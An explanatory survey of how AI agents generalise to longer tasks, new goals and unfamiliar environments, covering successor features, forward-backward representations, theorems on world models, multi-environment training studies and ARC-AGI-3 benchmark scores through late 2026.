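An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes 13% of 200-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors, and 82% if it repairs nine in ten. With these repairs, its success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but ten times more slowly. If the agent can notice and repeat every failed step without doing any damage, a 200-step task takes about 202 steps on average, and a small allowance for extra steps makes success almost certain.

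On longer tasks, the number of steps that can cause lasting damage matters most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person, which the agent could not take back. The remaining 96 actions could have gone wrong without doing harm.

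Recovery also requires the agent to do something different after a mistake. In the table tasks, the environment rejected wrong calls without damaging the tables, and the agent could make twice as many calls as the task required. A model that got the first four steps of a 16-step task right and then guessed at random between the two candidates, guessing again after each rejection, would have finished about 83% of tasks within that limit. With all tables visible, the actual model finished none. Its errors were probably not independent, and it may have repeated a rejected choice, as the deep Q-network did in the clothing game. Like that network, the model always took its most probable action, although it could also read an error message after each rejection.

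Training on longer recordings can teach an agent to persist, but this persistence can generalise to tasks that need no more work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned command-line tasks from recordings of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest recordings gave up too soon, while those trained on the longest were best at tasks that required recovery. On a text-editing task, however, an agent trained on recordings of intermediate length succeeded in five out of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average, while the agent trained on the longest succeeded in three and took 23. In another task, the agent trained on the longest recordings often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the program while trying to fix it.

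### Putting long tasks into training

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for including some long tasks in training from the beginning. They trained models from scratch in artificial worlds, such as an alchemy workshop and a livestock farm, where an agent makes items by combining simpler ones. This let them control exactly how long the training tasks were, which is impossible with a model trained on text from the internet.

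Learning individual skills was not enough for the models to combine them in long tasks. Adding a small amount of long-task data to pre-training improved long-range planning substantially. Models also generalised better to long tasks when they wrote out how each action would change the world, instead of predicting only the next action. Training on recordings of poor decisions did severe harm because the errors accumulated over a long task.

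Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, reach a similar conclusion with models that find shortest paths on maps. Their models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not raise the limit set by the data, and more computation at test time did not fix the failures. Unlike the grid-maze policy of Myers and colleagues, a language model has no built-in procedure for correcting its estimates of distance, and training on short paths did not teach it one.

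These findings conflict less with Kim and colleagues' than they first seem to. The clearest successes involved modest increases in length, from 30 empty cells to 45 or from four chained problems to eight. They also depended on training that reduced the number of decisions or already required the model to combine several steps. None of them shows that an agent can learn single steps and then carry out tasks of any length.

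Developers can also train agents directly on very long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first imitates long recordings, split into pieces that fit its context, and then trains by reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. The agent substantially outperformed strong baselines on extremely long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. If the test tasks are no longer than the training tasks, such results show that training at that length works, but they do not measure generalisation to longer tasks. Training at that length may be all a developer needs if users' tasks are no longer than those used in training.

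A higher limit on interactions isn't always better either. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), raising the limit from 15 to 50 during reinforcement learning improved results on AppWorld, where agents work across several simulated apps. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the same change made training unstable and lowered scores. The paper's method adjusts the limit during training and did best on both benchmarks. At the mid-training peak, it used about 25% less computation than ordinary GRPO.

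## Any goal in one environment

Tasks in the same environment can differ in their goal or reward as well as their length. People in the robot's building may send it to a room nobody has requested before, or ask it to collect letters instead of delivering parcels. The corridors and the effects of the robot's actions stay the same. Unlike the agents that ran past the coin, the robot receives the goal or reward as an input.

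The most ambitious definition of generalisation in a fixed environment covers every possible goal or reward. Some researchers have tried to build agents that accept new goals without further training, and others have proved what information any such agent would need.

### Universal value functions

An ordinary value function V(s) can generalise to states not seen in training. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained networks to generalise to unseen goals as well, by estimating V(s, g), the value of state s under the best policy for goal g.

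Their most efficient design starts from a table with one row for each state and one column for each goal. It finds a short list of numbers x(s) for each state and y(g) for each goal, so that their dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results) approximates the value in the table:

V(s, g) ≈ x(s) · y(g)

One network then learns to produce x(s) from the state, and another to produce y(g) from the goal. Training this way was about ten times faster than training to predict the values directly.

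The short lists also fill gaps in the table. Suppose each list has just one number. If the mail room has a value of 0.8 for goal A and 0.4 for goal B, and the lobby has a value of 0.4 for goal A, then the lobby's estimated value for goal B must be 0.2. This estimate is wrong if the lobby is next to goal B. Longer lists can represent such exceptions, but the network then needs more known values to determine the lists.

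Schaul and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where they could give the networks the true values for the training goals. In an in-distribution test, they trained on a random half of the goals and got useful behaviour on the other half. In another experiment, they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room grid, and the network learned to reach goals in the fourth. This test was out-of-distribution for goals, but the network had already been trained on the fourth room's squares as states. Because states and goals shared features, what it had learned about those squares as starting points could carry over to them as goals.

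### Successor features

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of request. A user might value parcels and letters differently, and change those values from day to day. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ describe what happened in one step, such as how many parcels the robot delivered and how many letters it collected. The weights w give the value of each. Since the weights stay the same throughout the task, they can come outside the sum of future rewards:

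Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w

Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature. They depend on the environment and the policy but not on the weights, so the agent can learn them once and reuse them. It can learn them with ordinary value-learning methods, using features in place of rewards.

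Suppose a robot has learned two policies. Their successor features from the mail room are (8, 1), meaning eight parcels and one letter, and (2, 6).

| Value of a parcel and a letter | Parcel policy (8, 1) | Letter policy (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 8 |
| (1, 1.2) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 6 |

The robot can compare the policies under any weights without making another trip. If nobody tells it the weights, it can estimate them from observed rewards by ordinary regression.

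### Combining old policies

The table picks one policy for the whole task, but the robot may do better by switching between them. Generalised policy improvement, the other half of Barreto and colleagues' method, compares all the old policies at every step:

π(s) = the action a with the highest maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)

Suppose a robot has two policies, one for fetching the building's only parcel and one for fetching its only letter, and each has the robot stop once it has the item. A new task gives one point for each item. If the parcel is nearer, the parcel policy has the higher value at first, so the robot fetches the parcel. That policy would then earn nothing more, so the robot switches to the letter policy. It collects both items, although it would collect only one by following either old policy alone.

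Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the combined policy is at least as good as the best old policy in every state. If each value estimate is within ε of the truth, then

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the combined policy can be at most 2 points worse than the best old one.

They also define transfer differently from the generalisation gap. An agent transfers what it has learned if training on additional tasks never makes it worse on any task. This compares the agent with a version of itself that had less training, not with the best possible performance. In the example with weights (1, 1), the robot is guaranteed a score of 9. Even if another policy could score 11 by delivering six parcels and collecting five letters, the robot might never find it.

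### Rewards outside the features

The method is also limited to rewards in the span of the features, meaning those that can be written as a weighted sum of them. If the features count only parcels and letters, no weights can represent a reward for visiting the kitchen, or a bonus for delivering a parcel and a letter together.

A separate feature for every possible transition would cover every reward, but a robot with 200 locations and four actions would need 200 × 4 × 200 = 160,000 features. Barreto and colleagues point out that only transitions with a non-zero reward need a feature, which helps if the designer knows in advance which transitions those are.

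A small mismatch does limited harm. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards outside the span. In a simple version of the argument, the best available weights predict the reward to within ξ at every step. Replacing the real reward with the predicted one then changes any policy's return by at most ξ/(1 − γ). The combined policy is therefore at most 2ξ/(1 − γ) worse than the best old policy, if the values are otherwise exact. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 leads to a shortfall of at most 0.2. For an error of 1, the bound is 20, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no return can then exceed 10.

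### Forward-backward representations

An agent can learn features from recordings that contain no rewards, so a designer does not have to choose them. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as an advantage of methods that predict future states directly. These methods estimate the successor measure M^π, which gives the probability of each future state and action, with the near future weighted more heavily. The value of a policy under any reward is then the average reward under M^π, up to a constant factor.

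Forward-backward representations approximate M^π with a dot product. One list of numbers, F, describes the current state and action. Another, B, describes the future state and action. When a user supplies a reward, the agent adapts in two steps:

1. It multiplies B by the reward for many recorded states and actions, and averages the results. This gives a short list z that summarises the reward.
2. In each state, it chooses the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

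*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of zero-shot methods as optimal performance on any reward, without more training or planning. It reports that forward-backward methods beat those based on successor features across a wider range of settings, but that earlier versions deteriorated on small datasets with little variety.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs lists at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. For a robot with 200 locations and four actions, each list would need at least 800 numbers. In a continuous environment, the lists would have to be infinitely long.

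Suppose the robot uses only 50 numbers. Step 1 linearly compresses 800 rewards, one for each state-action pair, into these 50 numbers, so some non-zero reward functions must produce a z of zero. The robot cannot distinguish them from having no reward at all. Multiplying such a reward function by 1,000 leaves z at zero but makes the error in the estimated value 1,000 times larger, so the error has no upper limit. A short representation may still work well for the rewards people request, but this depends on which rewards they request.

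Training is also difficult because F and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a simpler method, one-step FB, which learns the representation only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In small test problems, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than the original method's. Across ten simulated control domains, two with image inputs, it improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average.

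One improvement step does not generally produce an optimal policy. The simpler method is therefore trained towards a weaker policy, but it still scores higher, presumably because training comes closer to its target.

Other recent work addresses different weaknesses. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) collects data where the agent is most uncertain about future states, so the agent needs less of it. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improves results with more expressive networks. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that are not sums of rewards. The ordinary method can miss the best policy for such an objective when that policy must act randomly.

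### From goals to transition probabilities

An exact forward-backward representation also determines the environment's transition probabilities. Written as a matrix, the successor measure satisfies M = (1 − γ)I + γPM, where I is the identity matrix and P gives the probability of moving from each state-action pair to the next. M is invertible, so anyone who knows M can solve for P.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents of any design. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition function. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the original theorem, the agent sees the full state and never acts at random.

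The simplest goals require the agent to be in a given state or take a given action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these in order, and its depth is the length of the list. "Fetch the parcel, deliver it, then return to the charger" has depth 3. A composite goal offers alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

The agent must also satisfy a regret bound. For every composite goal of depth n or less,

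P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P(success)

If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ = 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. The bound applies to each goal separately, so good performance on common goals can't make up for failure on a rare one.

### Choosing between two bets

Suppose a sticky door opens with probability p each time the robot pushes it. To find p from the robot's choices alone, an engineer gives it a composite goal with two alternatives:

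- Turn left first. Then push the door ten times, coming back to it after each attempt, and have it open at most k times.
- Turn right first. Then do the same, but have it open more than k times.

The robot's first turn reveals which alternative it has chosen. The engineer repeats the question for different values of k. If p = 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal robot therefore turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. The engineer estimates p as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, without seeing the robot touch the door.

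An imperfect robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative if that is at least half as likely as the other. It must still turn right when k is 5 and left when k is 8, so it first turns left when k is 6, 7 or 8. This puts the estimate between 0.55 and 0.75.

Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves returning to the door and getting a particular result, and the first turn adds one more. For an agent that satisfies the regret bound up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

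|estimated p − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this bound for p = 0.5.

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A bound of 0.5 or more is useless here, because a guess of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from a value between 0 and 1. But the error shrinks as the depth grows, even for an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

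Rare events are harder to recover. If a floor tile gives way once in 1,000 steps, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the regret bound without learning about the tile.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Suppose the robot's goal is to open the door in the next step. It needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not whether pushing works 60% or 90% of the time.

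Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot bound any transition probability from the choices of an agent with only immediate goals, even if the agent is optimal. They consider an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so any set of choices is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

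### Recovering a model in practice

The researchers tested a simpler extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then queried them on goals of different depths. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 |
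|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more when the agent had seen enough of the environment. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Extraction still worked when average regret was low, which suggests the strict condition is stronger than necessary, at least in a small environment.

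Richens and colleagues describe the mean error as covering every combination of state, action and outcome. The probabilities of an action's 20 outcomes add up to 1, so a model that assigned zero to all of them would have a mean error of only 0.05. Compared with that baseline, the agents with 500 training steps yielded a very poor model, and even an error of 0.031 is a modest improvement.

The agents were also model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan. The experiment shows that querying an agent can recover a model its designers built into it, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model develops one.

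### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can act at random, provided δ is less than one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets about the door succeeds half the time whatever p is, because exactly one of the bets will come true. It therefore meets the regret bound at δ = 0.5, but its choices can't be used to estimate p. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier bet whenever the two bets' probabilities differ enough. The bound on the error still shrinks with depth, but it is looser than for an agent that never acts at random. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 101, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

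Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original method needs goals that can be met in a huge number of ways, such as "at most seven openings in ten attempts", which covers every possible order of openings and failures within that limit. The new method offers the robot just two sequences, such as three openings in a row or a single failure. If p = 0.7, these have probabilities of 34% and 30%, so an optimal robot chooses the three openings. If the choice is between four openings and a single failure, it chooses the failure, because four openings have a probability of only 24%. These two choices are enough to place p between 0.68 and 0.72.

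The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if every state looks the same. After its first action, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually come back to the door and the goal has no time limit. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve the goal without realising it. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result might also be false for goals defined by what the agent observes, because if all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for every such goal without knowing any transition probability.

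### Having the information and using it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem supports this if "model" means information that someone can extract from the policy. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show how the agent uses that information, or whether the agent plans with it.

Suppose engineers use a model of the building to work out the best action for every goal and history, store the answers in a table, and delete the model. A robot that follows the table satisfies the theorem, and we could recover the door's probability by asking it about bets. But when the robot chooses an action, it only looks up an entry and makes no prediction about the door.

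Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by looking for one inside its network, altering it and checking whether the agent's actions change accordingly. Richens and colleagues contrast such studies with their own method, which needs access only to the agent's choices. Their method estimates the real environment, and this estimate may differ from what the agent would predict.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" for systems as different as video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Whether a policy contains a world model can therefore depend on the definition used.

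The premise also requires more than most users would. If the sticky door is the only way to room 80, a robot that keeps pushing until it opens is optimal for reaching that room, whether the door opens 60% or 90% of the time. We can infer the probability from the robot's behaviour only if it must also choose well between bets about the door. The theorem requires such choices for every transition in the model. Cifuentes's goals are easier to state, but people who want parcels delivered would seldom ask for them either.

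A robot could therefore handle every ordinary request in its building without containing the complete model that the theorem describes. It would still need to know a good deal about the building, such as which corridors connect and which routes are quicker. Richens and colleagues suggest that other sets of simple tasks may be enough to imply a world model, and leave identifying them to future work.

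### What an agent must remember

In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the environment's rules never change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that faces several versions of an environment and isn't told which one it is in. Suppose a robot's motor is sometimes wired backwards. Reaching the same goal from the same position at a junction then requires opposite commands, depending on the wiring.

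Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must have different memories in them when it reaches the junction. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the junction, Δ the minimum cost of a wrong command there, and t the time of arrival. If the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible, it gives a wrong command at the junction with probability at most

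η = ε / (ργᵗΔ)

The distance between the two distributions of memories, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is then at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are upper bounds on how often the agent chooses wrongly in each version. If both are 10%, the distance is at least 0.8.

Another theorem concerns recovering the transition probabilities from memory. If the memory is good enough to predict the values of certain test goals, each of which depends only on what happens at the next step, then a decoder can approximately predict the next state from the memory and the chosen action. This conclusion is close to the assumption, since predicting the values of enough one-step goals already amounts to predicting the next state.

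The researchers tested both ideas in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with a goal at the end of each arm. In one version, the up and down commands are swapped. The agent sees its position and its goal, but has to try a command to find out which version it is in. The table gives results averaged over eight training runs. The last two columns show the error in predicting the next state at the fork, first using the agent's internal representation and then always guessing the most common outcome.

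| Agent | Success rate | Error from representation | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three steps, with actions | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, states only | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, but told the version | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always picking an arm, because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. When the other agents first reached the fork, their internal representations did not reveal the version. After they had tried an arm and come back, a simple classifier identified the version from them with 97% to 100% accuracy.

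Of the agents with memory, the one that remembered three steps succeeded most often, ahead of both recurrent networks. But its representation reduced the error in predicting the next state by only about 30%, compared with 63% for the best predictor, the recurrent network that saw only states. The differences in success are uncertain because each agent had only eight runs, but they don't suggest that agents do better when researchers can decode more of the environment from their memory.

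## Unfamiliar environments

A robot that can reach every room in its own building may still fail in a hospital, where the lifts need a keycard and some doors open only from the nurses' desk. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a new environment like this from a new task, which changes what the agent should achieve. A new environment changes how the agent interacts with its surroundings, for example which actions it has, what they do and what it observes.

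Researchers have two main approaches to environments the agent was not trained in. One is to train on such a broad range of environments that few are unfamiliar, which keeps the in-distribution definition of generalisation but enlarges the distribution. The other is to accept that some environments will be new and measure how quickly the agent learns in them.

### Making the distribution wider

Zhu writes the goal of broad training as finding the policy with the highest value of

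E_{e,g} [ E[ r_g(s₀, a₀) + r_g(s₁, a₁) + … ] ]

where e is an environment and g a task, both drawn at random, and r_g is the reward for that task. This is the usual in-distribution objective, with the whole environment as part of the context. If the distribution can produce hospitals, a robot that works in a hospital it has never seen is generalising in-distribution, and the hold-out argument applies to it. A test is only ever out-of-distribution relative to some training distribution, and developers can change that distribution.

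Domain randomisation is an early form of this idea. Engineers who train a robot in simulation vary the textures, lighting, object properties or physics at random, so that the real world looks like one more variation. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The method depends on the engineers randomising the right things, since varying the lighting gives a robot no practice at opening locked doors with keycards.

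Measuring success in new environments also takes many test environments. By the Hoeffding bound, testing on 50 randomly drawn environments estimates average success in new ones only to within 19 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind took the approach much further in 2021 with XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds and games for one or more players. Its agents trained on 3.4 million tasks in about 4,000 worlds. They earned at least some reward on all but a handful of the generator's held-out tasks, and those few were impossible even for people. They also made progress on games that researchers had written by hand and kept out of training, such as hide and seek.

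DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, followed in 2023. Its tasks included rules for turning objects into other objects, and the agent often had to discover these rules by experiment. AdA got several attempts at each new task and kept a memory of its earlier attempts, while its network weights stayed fixed. In terms of the epistemic POMDP, it used its early attempts to work out which environment it was in. It adapted to held-out tasks about as quickly as people did.

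AdA therefore combines the two answers, since broad training enabled it to learn quickly during the test. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot generalisation excludes methods that use data from the test environment before the evaluation, but allows a policy to adapt within an episode. By this definition, AdA's test is zero-shot if all the attempts together count as one episode, but not if each attempt counts separately. XLand's worlds share controls and basic physics, so neither agent had to cope with a completely new interface.

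### Training in one environment

Language-model agents can move between very different interfaces because the interfaces all use text. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

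| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of 3.44 points in unseen environments, compared with about 41 in the training environment. The smaller model gained 3.32 points. Transfer was better between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model had learned to write better search queries.

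Training on BabyAI cut the same model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which the agent came to rely on. But BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so this explanation is incomplete. The researchers also trained a model on all five environments together, with good results, but that left no unfamiliar environment to test it in.

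*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. After training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The drop partly reflects forgetting, because the starting model had already trained briefly on WebShop.

Their remedy resembles domain randomisation. During training, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. The Sokoban agent then scored 24.8% on WebShop, recovering about half of the loss. On average across the unseen environments, the extra text helped in all six combinations of starting model and training environment. It didn't help in every test, and it mostly reduced the harm from training rather than making agents better than they were before it.

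Liu and colleagues also tried a starting model that had imitated examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and a science simulation. The imitation stage reduced later losses in the environments it covered but left the model more vulnerable to losses in Sokoban, which it did not cover. Sokoban training now lowered the model's WebShop score only from 38.3% to 34.0%. WebShop training lowered its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas that score had not fallen without the imitation stage.

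### Training in hundreds

Training on more environments improves accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They held out 50 at random and trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest. Accuracy on the held-out environments rose with each larger set for all four models. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain came from the variety of problems rather than their number.

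The program also added a harder level to an environment once the model solved 90% of problems at the current top level. Training on all 400 environments raised a strong small model's average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. But the model answers each problem in a single response, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can act in an unfamiliar world.

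*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, trains agents that act in their environments. An automated system built 1,978 environments, each with a database and software tools that can read or change it. As the number of training environments grew, the average score on four outside test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. Many of the environments were based on descriptions of real tool servers, and one of the outside benchmarks also uses such servers, so some tests may have been fairly similar to the training environments.

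*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern with only 85 environments. Scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. However, the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain was to be expected.

### Which variety transfers

A developer can add variety by writing new tasks, changing the tools or finding new worlds. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured what each is worth. They define the loss as L = −log(success rate) and fit

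L = K·D^(−α) + L_∞

where D is the amount of one kind of variety and L_∞ is the loss that remains however much of it there is. A larger exponent α means that the loss falls faster. The last column follows from the formula.

| What increases | Exponent α | Cut in removable loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as different code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structure, such as different tools or rules in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
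| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Repeated attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content, such as new problems in a known world | 0.07 | 5% |

In one comparison, He and colleagues fixed the number of training environments at 64 and kept the amount of training the same. Agents trained on 64 variants of one code repository solved 18.0% of tasks in repositories not used in training, while agents trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%.

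New content in a known world resembles new levels of the same game, so these exponents suggest that training on more CoinRun levels would do little to improve performance in a different game. The exponent for worlds comes from a narrow range, since the pool for software tasks covered only 11 repositories. By He and colleagues' estimate, new worlds are the best purchase only if each costs less than about $40, and a repository with working tests may well cost more.

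Broad training works in these experiments, but the new environments were roughly the same type as the training environments. None of the studies shows how broad the training distribution must be to cover an arbitrary new environment.

### Skill bought with data

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, objects to using performance alone as evidence of generalisation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. The skill reflects what the developers supplied and may not help with tasks they didn't foresee. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are.

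Suppose two robots each deliver 90% of their parcels in a new hospital, but one trained in 10,000 buildings and the other in ten. On Chollet's account, the second robot generalises better because it got the same result from less experience. A hospital manager has no reason to prefer it for work in that hospital. The difference matters when the manager asks for something outside both robots' experience, and to a researcher who wants to know what the learning method can do.

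The definition is hard to apply. A tester needs to know what each system was trained on, and the leading AI companies don't publish this. It is also unclear how to compare a language model's training with a person's years of ordinary life. Finally, by the no-free-lunch argument, no system learns efficiently in every possible environment, so the tester must choose what knowledge to allow.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

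ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small computer games that tests how efficiently an agent learns. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undoing a move and selecting a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

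The games' designers allow only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, simple physics, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games are different enough, the designers look for a single program that solves both. If that program is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

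There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55 each. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

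S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The value h is the number of actions taken by the median person among those who completed the level, or by the person just above the median. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, although official tests stop an agent at five times h. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Computation inside the model doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience the agent needs, not how much computing power it uses.

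*EdgeBench* (2026) measures learning during the test over a much longer period. Five agents worked on 134 realistic tasks for at least 12 hours each. Their average progress followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 score, which measures only how many actions an agent needed, such a curve can show whether the agent is still improving.

### From under 1% to 100%

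At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. An agent would get the same score by matching the human baseline on the first level of four of the 55 games and solving nothing else. Scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
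| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (setup not labelled) |

The July scores and the November scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard scores for November come from two 2026 posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

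In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses older material when the record gets long. ARC Prize added the adapted setup after a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that the official test discarded that model's reasoning after every action, and that OpenAI argued a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model.

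ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning it could do. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning. Much of its shortfall in the standard setup therefore came from failing to keep track of what it had learned.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once the leading models had worked out the rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games.

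### Practice or fast learning

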